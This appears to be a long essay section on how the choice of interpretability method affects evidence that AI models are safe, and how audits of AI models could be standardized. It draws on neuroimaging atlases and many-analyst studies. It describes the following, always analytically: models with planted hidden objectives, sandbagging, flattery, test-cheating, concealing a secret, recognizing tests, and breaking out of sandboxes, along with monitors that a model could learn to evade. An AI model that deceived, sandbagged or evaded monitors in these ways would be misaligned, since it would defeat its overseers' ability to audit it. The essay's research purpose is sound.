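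*Influence of ROI selection on resting state functional connectivity* (Sohn, Yoo and colleagues, 2015) compared brain regions that were the same for everyone with regions fitted to each person. It found that the common regions gave inaccurate measurements of connectivity. The two approaches also showed different changes with age, so a researcher's conclusions about how aging affects the brain would depend partly on which regions the researcher used.

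A small calculation shows how a shared map can create a difference between groups. Suppose that the activity of region A follows that of region B exactly in everybody, while A's neighbor is equally active but unrelated to both. The atlas draws A's border slightly wrong, so that a share $m$ of the signal it assigns to A really comes from the neighbor. The measured correlation between A and B is then

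$$r = \frac{1-m}{\sqrt{(1-m)^2 + m^2}}$$

If $m$ is 10% in healthy people, $r$ is about 0.99. If patients' brains are laid out a little differently and $m$ is 40% for them, $r$ is about 0.83. The patients' connection then looks weaker even though it is just as strong. A misplaced border can also hide a real difference. Levi, Chopra and colleagues (2023) examined this risk in *The effect of using group-averaged or individualized brain parcellations*, using scans from 121 people in the early stages of psychosis and 57 people without it.

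A map made from one population can also fit another poorly. *Replicability of Functional Brain Networks* (2026) used atlases derived from adults to study people whose average age was in adolescence, and warns that this could bias the borders. An SAE trained on web pages and then used on a model's conversations might have the same problem.

Some conclusions depend less than others on the choice of map. *Benchmarking resting state fMRI connectivity pipelines for classification* also reports that researchers could predict with robust accuracy whether people's eyes were open or closed, despite differences in how they processed the scans. This makes sense because a classifier can combine many connections without depending on any particular one being right. Two groups with different dictionaries might likewise both build good deception detectors and still disagree about which latents represent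 deception.

Neuroscientists have started to standardize the translation between atlases, which doesn't require them to choose one. *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results* (2025) introduced software that compares a new brain map with several published atlases at once. It measures overlap with the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times \text{points in both areas}}{\text{points in the first} + \text{points in the second}}$$

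For example, suppose a study finds activity at 100 points. One atlas has an "attention" network of 150 points that includes 75 of the active ones, for a score of 0.60. Another has a "control" network of 300 points that includes 90 of the active ones, for a score of 0.45. The study could report both scores, and readers who know either atlas would understand roughly where the activity was. The software also tests whether each overlap is larger than expected by chance. The paper recommends that future studies report how their labels correspond to those in several atlases from independent laboratories.

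This is probably the best model for a feature vocabulary, but it relies on a shared space, which interpretability only partly has. Any two atlases can be laid over the same brain because both assign labels to places. Latents from two SAEs on the same layer also share a space, but latents from different models don't. Researchers would have to compare those by the texts that activate them, which is like comparing two atlases by the tasks that activate their regions.

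Interpretability researchers have it easier in another respect, because every copy of Qwen3-4B has the same weights, whereas no two brains are the same. They face the problem of fitting one map to many individuals only when they reuse a dictionary on a related model.

### One dataset, many teams

If the choice of method can change the answer, a field might want everyone to use the same one. Many-analyst studies measure how much researchers disagree when they choose their own methods. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. All the teams had the same records, which covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs.

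The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in this direction, and nine found no significant effect. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.

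That range slightly exaggerates the disagreement. The highest estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, and 24 of the 29 estimates were between 1.02 and 1.48. Still, if only one of these teams, chosen at random, had done the study, there would have been a 31% chance that it reported no significant effect.

Agreeing on the type of statistical model would have helped only somewhat.

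| Type of model | Teams | Teams with a significant effect | Range of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 15 | 11 | 0.96 to 1.48 |
| Poisson | 6 | 4 | 0.89 to 2.93 |
| Linear | 6 | 3 | 1.03 to 1.28 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 1.71 to 2.88 |

The 15 teams that used logistic models still disagreed about whether there was an effect, partly because they adjusted for different things, such as a player's position or height. Together, the 29 teams used 21 different sets of adjustments. If every interpretability group agreed to train SAEs, they would still have a similar amount of freedom, since each would choose its own layer, dictionary size, set of prompts and rule for which latents count.

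It would also have been hard to pick the best analysis in advance. Teams with more statistical expertise disagreed about as much as the others. Analyses that other teams rated highly had a median odds ratio of 1.31, against 1.28 for those with lower ratings. (Experience may matter more in some fields. The title of *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025), a study of a technique that measures brain activity with light, lists it as a source of variation.)

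Comparing the analyses did expose a possible flaw. One team's leader noticed that adjusting for a player's club and league might explain why some teams had found no effect. The records listed only each player's club at the time of data collection, but many of the red cards came from earlier in the player's career. The organizers asked the ten teams that had made these adjustments to rerun their analyses without them, and let them decide which version to keep. If all 29 teams had followed a standard that included the club, probably nobody would have had a reason to look for the flaw.

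The teams' opinions also converged after they discussed the results. By the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown, a more careful conclusion than many single studies would produce.

A larger project, the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study, published in 2020, gave 70 teams the same brain scans. The scans came from 108 people making decisions under risk, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025). Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether activity in a certain brain region was related to some feature of the task.

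No two teams analyzed the scans in the same way. On one question, 59 of the 70 teams found a significant result, while on each of three others, only four did. On the remaining five, between 15 and 26 teams did. Researchers who bet on the outcomes beforehand expected more significant results than the teams found.

The teams agreed more than their answers suggest. Before answering, each team mapped how strong the evidence was at every point in the brain. Many of these maps were very similar even when the answers differed, since a small difference in evidence can move a result across the threshold for significance. When the organizers combined the maps, they found substantial agreement about which regions were active. Interpretability researchers could make such pooling possible by publishing a score for every latent they tested, not just the names of those that passed a threshold. But pooling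 works well only if the individual analyses are sound, and *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes that this method assumes they all are.

Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, identify three pitfalls that contributed to the disagreement in such studies and suggest ways to avoid them. If they're right, better statistical practice would reduce that disagreement without requiring everyone to use the same model.

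In most of the comparisons of decomposition methods discussed so far, a single group ran all the methods. This isolates the effect of the method well, but it doesn't show how much the results depend on the group. A many-analyst study could give 30 teams Qwen3-4B and the prompts about the secret word, and ask each team which parts make the model conceal it. Exercises in which several people look for a goal hidden in a model are fairly similar, but they test whether people find a known answer rather than whether they agree when the answer is unknown.

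Such a study would be harder to score than the one about red cards, because the soccer analysts were all estimating roughly the same number, whereas interpretability teams would return lists of different kinds of parts. But researchers can change something inside a network and run it again, which they can't do with a soccer season. The organizers could ask each team to predict the model's output after an intervention that none of them has tried, and compare those predictions even if the parts weren't comparable.

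### A few datasets for a whole field

Tests can become standards without anyone requiring them. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets machine-learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020, with records from a website that tracks papers and their datasets. They grouped papers by task, such as face recognition, and measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a task has $n$ datasets and papers use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, the version they used is

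$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n \sum_j x_j}$$

A coefficient of 0 means papers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets would have this coefficient if one of them accounted for 70% of the uses and the others for 10% each. After allowing for the size and age of tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years.

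The datasets also came from few places. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all uses. (The public dictionaries in interpretability come from even fewer.)

This happened even though alternatives were available. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets had been made for that task, yet about 58% of the papers used ones borrowed from another. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.5% of papers used a dataset designed for it. Koch and colleagues point out that researchers have an incentive to use a well-known dataset because it makes their results look more credible, even if a less familiar one would suit the problem better.

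Concentration has benefits. A wealthy institution can pay to make a dataset that others use for free, and researchers can compare results without arguing about how to measure them. Koch and colleagues think this helped machine learning advance quickly. They measured concentration but not whether it did harm, so their study doesn't show that the field would have done better with more variety.

The harms they discuss came to light mainly when people examined the datasets themselves. Audits found large racial and gender biases in popular collections of faces, which wouldn't have shown up in the scores of models trained and tested on them. Of eight widely used face-recognition datasets, two have since been retracted, one of them over serious ethical violations. Papers that relied on those datasets couldn't be retracted so easily. Ye and colleagues ran a comparable check in interpretability by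 putting an untrained network through the usual tests, and found that it scored surprisingly well.

Concentration rose less among tasks that involve language. One explanation Koch and colleagues offer, but didn't test, is that language datasets are easier to make. If so, tools that make tests easier to build might increase variety more than urging researchers to conform less.

A dictionary doesn't carry over to new models, so it is unlikely to dominate for as long as a popular dataset can. Test suites such as *SAEBench* are more like datasets, because researchers can keep using the same tasks when the models change. But their scores are harder to interpret, because there is no answer key for a model's features. Most machine-learning datasets come with answers supplied by people, so a high score at least means that a model agrees with those people.

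Koch and colleagues welcome a new conference track that rewards researchers for making datasets, but doubt it will be enough, because a few wealthy institutions created most of the datasets in use. They also want funding for people at less wealthy institutions to build good ones. Funding alone might not be enough to establish a second suite of interpretability tests, perhaps one designed by people who work on weight-based methods. Researchers will have little reason to use it as long as reviewers ask for scores on the first.

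## What the choice does to safety evidence

AI developers have begun to cite evidence about a model's internals when they argue that it is safe to release. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model has a hidden fault, such as a tendency to deceive users in rare situations. It examines the model with an SAE and then with a transcoder, and finds nothing either time. Whether the second result adds anything depends on how often each method misses a fault and whether the two tend to miss the same ones.

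### What a second clean result adds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 new models have a hidden fault. A method gives a clean result for 20% of the faulty models and 90% of the sound ones, so it clears 20 faulty models and 810 sound ones. One clean result therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 20 in 830, or about 2.4%.

Suppose a second method has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first method's. It would clear 4 of the 20 faulty models that the first method cleared (20%) and 729 of the 810 sound ones (90%). A model cleared by both methods would then have a 4 in 733 chance of being faulty, or about 0.5%.

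If the two methods share every error, the second always repeats the first one's result, so the chance of a fault stays at 2.4%, even though the company could truthfully report that two methods had found nothing. An error that several checks share because they rely on the same thing is called a common-cause error.

Most real pairs of methods probably fall somewhere in between. Let $c$ be the probability that the second method simply repeats the first one's result, and suppose it is independent otherwise. Then

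$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{both clean}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.2\,[c + 0.2(1-c)]}{0.1 \times 0.2\,[c + 0.2(1-c)] + 0.9 \times 0.9\,[c + 0.9(1-c)]}$$

| How often the second method repeats the first ($c$) | Chance of a fault after two clean results |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.5% |
| 25% of the time | 1.1% |
| 50% of the time | 1.5% |
| Always | 2.4% |

Even if the second method repeats the first only a quarter of the time, the remaining risk is nearly twice what it would be if the two were fully independent.

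Using more methods also produces more false alarms. One method flags 10% of the sound models, while at least one of two independent methods flags 19% of them, and somebody has to investigate each case.

### Games with a planted fault

Nobody can measure these error rates on real models, because nobody knows which ones have hidden faults. Researchers therefore train a fault into a model and see whether others can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game like this with a model whose hidden objective was to please reward models, the automated scorers that guide training. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and that teams used them by looking at which latents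 were active.

This result was encouraging, but it gives only a very rough miss rate, because one failure in four attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 80%. Since the teams had several techniques, their success doesn't show how well an SAE would have done alone. They also all investigated the same faulty model, so the game can't show how often they would have reported a fault in a sound one.

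A later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), did include sound models. In the trial round, one team prepared two models that deliberately underperformed on tests and three ordinary ones, and another team had to tell them apart. The trial was easy by design, because the first team made only a token effort to hide the sandbagging and gave the ordinary models no distracting odd behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in the full game, black-box access, which only lets investigators give a model inputs and read its outputs, wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models.

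People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so each game provides little data. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one model flatters every user, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code.

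Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Each model then received one of two kinds of training against confessing, one of which was more effective.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It ended every investigation with ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success. It could always chat with the model, and the table shows its results when it also had another tool.

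| Extra tool | What the tool does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% success |
| Prefilling, user sampling, text completion | Get the model to continue text in an unusual position, such as the middle of its own answer or the user's next message | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model | The helper writes many varied inputs at once | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Petri | Provides test conversations that another agent has already held | 30.9% |
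| Honesty steering | Pushes activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |
| Prefill-based steering | Pushes activations towards confession | Better than chat alone on 8 of 14 behaviors |
| Activation oracle | A language model describes the activations in words | Better than chat alone on 8 of 14 behaviors |
| SAE | Lists the active latents | Little benefit on any type of model |
| Logit lens | Shows which output words a middle layer already favors | Little benefit on any type of model |

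The last five rows show the internal tools. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, these tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. That average includes honesty steering, which lowered the agent's success rate by 11 points; the other four tools averaged about 51%. On models with the more effective training against confessing, the internal tools were on average 3 to 4 points worse than chat alone.

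The poor result for SAEs reflects the particular SAE tested more than the method. The researchers used a single-layer SAE that Goodfire had published for the original Llama model, so it was trained before the model was given the behaviors the agent was looking for. Few groups would train their own SAE for a model with 70 billion parameters, so this is a realistic test of what a reference artifact offers an auditor. It doesn't show what an SAE trained on the altered models would have found.

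The agent also failed to use some good evidence. For the model that cheats at programming, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. The miss rate therefore depends on both the tool and the investigator. Haiku 4.5 was a small model when it came out in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

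Every model in *AuditBench* has a fault, so the benchmark can measure misses but not false alarms. The honesty steering result suggests that false alarms matter, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

### The same fault, trained in differently

In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects what interpretability tools can find. They gave small language models, with about a billion parameters, one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. They used seven methods to train each quirk into the models, and adjusted the training so that most of the models showed a given quirk about equally often. This meant that if a quirk was easier to find in one model than another, the difference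 wasn't just due to how strong the quirk was.

The results still varied widely. The most realistic training method mixed examples of the quirk into the data from a stage of the model's original training, instead of adding a separate round of training at the end. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret.

A procedure that needs fewer resources had a similar effect. The researchers had a model with a quirk write answers, then trained a clean model of another type on those answers. With an activation oracle, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in those trained on another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data are stylistically unnatural and leave traces that a tool can detect, and that a model trained on another's ordinary-sounding answers doesn't inherit those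 traces.

If we loosely treat these figures as detection rates, and keep the invented 10% prior and 10% false-alarm rate, then a clean result at a detection rate of 41.1% lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 6.8%. At 16.3%, a clean result lowers the chance only to 9.4%, which is hardly worth reporting. An auditor who relied on the method's score from the first kind of model when testing the second would be far too confident in a clean result.

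No training method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest or hardest to detect, and the order changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. A field that chose its standard tool by testing on one kind of planted quirk might have chosen a different tool if it had tested on another. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

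The tools also worked best when they could compare the altered model with the version from before the training. An auditor of a new commercial model often has no such earlier version, and a fault that developed gradually would also be in many of the earlier versions.

These were tiny models with benign quirks, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about deception in a large model. But error rates seem unlikely to be less sensitive to training in larger models, whose training is longer and more complicated. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways, including on another model's answers, and matching the models on how strongly they show the behavior.

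### When two methods count as one

The arithmetic for two clean results needs one more number besides the error rates, which is how far the methods make the same mistakes. An SAE and a transcoder trained on the same model don't share all of them. Even two SAEs that differ only in seed have different dictionaries, so a concept without a latent in one may have a latent in the other. But several sources of error affect both tools:

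- Both learn from the same text. If the fault shows only in situations that the text doesn't cover, neither dictionary has much reason to include a latent for it. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a refusal feature identified on chat-formatted data failed to carry over to ordinary web text.
- Both describe a concept as one or a few directions, and two tools with the same activation function have similar trouble with concepts of other shapes.
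- The same people usually run both, on the same prompts, with labels from the same language model.

One behavior in *AuditBench* shows how much the prompts matter. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the five internal tools helped the agent find this. For the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle, Sheshadri and colleagues collected activations on 50 generic prompts, which presumably didn't include a user who claimed to work at Anthropic. If so, the relevant activity never occurred, and an auditor who ran all three tools would have had clean results from each because no method of reading those activations could have found the behavior.

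A black-box tool found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the invented users often said they were from Anthropic.

Methods can overlap even more closely than this. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiment, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and steering all used the same measured differences in activations. At a model's last layer, the Jacobian lens is mathematically equivalent to the logit lens, so similar scores from the two lenses there are not independent evidence.

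Two different sparse methods trained on the same activations therefore provide more evidence than one check but less than two independent checks. Researchers can estimate how much more by running both methods on many models with planted faults and counting the faults that both miss. If each method misses 20 faults in 100 and their errors are independent, about 4 faults should escape both. If 12 do, the second method repeats the first about half the time ($c = 0.5$).

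Such a count would show some overlap even between methods with nothing in common, because some faults are simply harder to find. Suppose half of all faults are easy and each method misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each method misses 35%. The average miss rate is still 20%, but the share of faults that both methods miss rises from 4% to 6.25%, and the chance of a fault after two clean results rises from 0.5% to about 0.85%. The count would also depend on how the researchers planted the faults, for the reasons Szablewski and colleagues give.

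Adding a different kind of evidence is likely to reduce the overlap more than adding another dictionary. In *AuditBench*, Petri did slightly worse overall than chat alone, but it helped with different behaviors. The agent recognized a model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 of 64 without it. It recognized a model with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with Petri and 60 of 64 without it. Choosing tools by overall score would have meant dropping Petri, even though it was better for finding excessive deference.

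### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on a new model, usually published at the model's release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described several kinds of internal evidence in its 2026 cards.

The summary of Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasoning. That report is close to a safety case because it argues from eight numbered claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that were adversarial by design, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment.

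Anthropic says each of the four reasons makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely". As with combining clean results, the strength of this conclusion depends on whether the reasons could fail separately. For example, if the tests share a blind spot across generations of models, good experience with earlier models and good test results for the current ones could be misleading for the same reason.

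The cards from earlier in the year are more specific about internal methods. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. It also reported that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive, which would be hard to tell from outputs alone.

Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals that describes recurring methods and large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outsider's summary, the methods included an SAE trained on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The card for Opus 4.7 also has a section with the same title.

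In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a network influence one another, in its audit of Opus 4.6. Three months later, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reported that the same audit had used natural language autoencoders. In this method, one copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

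Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts, which is a good use of several methods. This check is weaker if the second technique also relies on a language model derived from the one under study, as an activation oracle often does.

Outsiders can repeat very little of this because they can't collect activations from Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights aren't published. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so anyone can test the method, but not the finding about Opus 4.6.

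Independent testers don't necessarily supply the missing evidence. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, with 10 business days of access through an API (an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs). METR studied whether the model could speed up AI research and didn't try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

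Anthropic's behavioral results are easier to compare across models. In one test, the company gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

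Nobody can make a similar series from the statement that a model was aware of its transgressions. Even a number, such as how often a "guilt" latent was active, wouldn't be comparable with the one in the next card if the company had trained a new SAE for the new model. A company could avoid this by fixing a set of transcripts, some with transgressive actions and some without, and reporting how well each new model's internal activity separates the two kinds.

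The behavioral series has its own weakness. Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. A drop from 39% to 3.1% could mean that the model is better behaved, or partly that it recognizes the test. Internal evidence could help distinguish between these explanations. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic draws on interpretability research, along with monitoring during training, transcript reviews and external testing.

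### Choosing the cleanest result

So far the arithmetic has favored variety, but it assumed that the company reports every result. Suppose instead that a developer can use any of five independent methods and has to publish only one. Each method catches a fault 80% of the time, so all five catch it with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. The rest of the time, at least one method misses the fault and gives the developer a clean result to publish:

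$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

So 67 of the 100 faulty models in the earlier example could come with a clean result, as could nearly all of the 900 sound ones. A reader who knows only that one method found nothing will estimate a 2.4% chance of a fault, when the correct figure is 67 in 967, or about 7%.

This gets worse as the methods become more independent. If all five made the same errors, the chance of finding a method that misses the fault would stay at 20%. Independent methods help an honest developer catch more faults, but they also give one who reports selectively more varied results to choose from.

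Researchers can report selectively without intending to mislead. If they recheck worrying latents but not reassuring ones, the published results will make the model look safer than the evidence supports. Standardizing on SAEs wouldn't prevent this, because training five SAEs at different layers still gives researchers five chances to get a reassuring result.

The remedy is to name the methods, with their settings, before looking at the model and then report all of them. A developer who commits to one method is back to missing 20% of faults. One who commits to five can do much better with a simple rule, such as investigating whenever at least two raise an alarm. A faulty model escapes only if four or five of the methods miss the fault:

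$$0.2^5 + 5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^4 \approx 0.007$$

The rule misses 0.7% of faults, compared with 20% for a single method. It also flags only about 8% of sound models, compared with 10% for a single method. The benefit would be smaller if the methods shared errors, but the reader would see every result and could judge how much weight to give their agreement.

This is a reporting rule, the second of the five levels of standardization. It lets a developer use any methods, provided it chooses them beforehand.

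### What auditors and regulators need

Before auditors can give a clean result any weight, they need to know how often the method misses faults and raises false alarms. *AuditBench* could supply part of this if it also included models without faults, and Szablewski and colleagues' models could show how much the rates vary with training. Given that variation, a range of miss rates would be more accurate than a single figure. Auditors would also need to know how often pairs of methods miss the same fault, which nobody seems to publish yet.

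If a developer changes its methods for every model, regulators may be unable to tell whether safety is improving from one release to the next, even if the developer names the methods in advance. But never changing the methods would keep poor ones in use. A reasonable compromise is to run the old and new methods side by side for at least one release, so that readers can connect the two series of results.

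A regulator also has to decide what a finding means. Lee and colleagues give the example of translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a choice of gender. Suppose the model chooses the masculine, and researchers trace that choice to one neuron. If every doctor in their data is a man and every man is a doctor, they can't tell whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is assigning gender by profession, which might violate a rule against using protected characteristics, but if it represents "male", its role in the choice isn't evidence of bias.

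The neuron's activity is the same on either reading, so a regulator should ask for test sentences that distinguish them, such as sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs. A latent labeled "deception" should be tested the same way, using texts that discuss deception without anyone being deceived and texts in which someone deceives another person but the topic is never mentioned. A standard could specify such texts without choosing between SAEs and transcoders.

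Developers can train models to pass public tests. Anthropic already monitors activations during reinforcement learning. If a developer used such readings as a training signal, the model could learn to stop activating the features in a particular dictionary while the fault remained. An auditor could guard against this by registering one extra method or set of prompts with a third party and keeping it from the developer until the test. This works only if the field maintains more methods than the standard requires.

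Barez and colleagues warn that partial or incorrect understanding could create false confidence when interpretability is used for safety. A certificate of "no deception features found" could encourage such confidence, because people outside the field wouldn't know which dictionary the auditor used or what it tends to miss. It would be safer to certify that the developer ran the methods it had named, with stated error rates, and to publish every result.

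An auditor can't check even that much through an API, which returns only text. Somebody outside the company has to be able to run the named methods on the model's activations, or at least watch the developer do it. A shared file format would make this easier, because the auditor could bring tools that already work instead of learning each company's private software.
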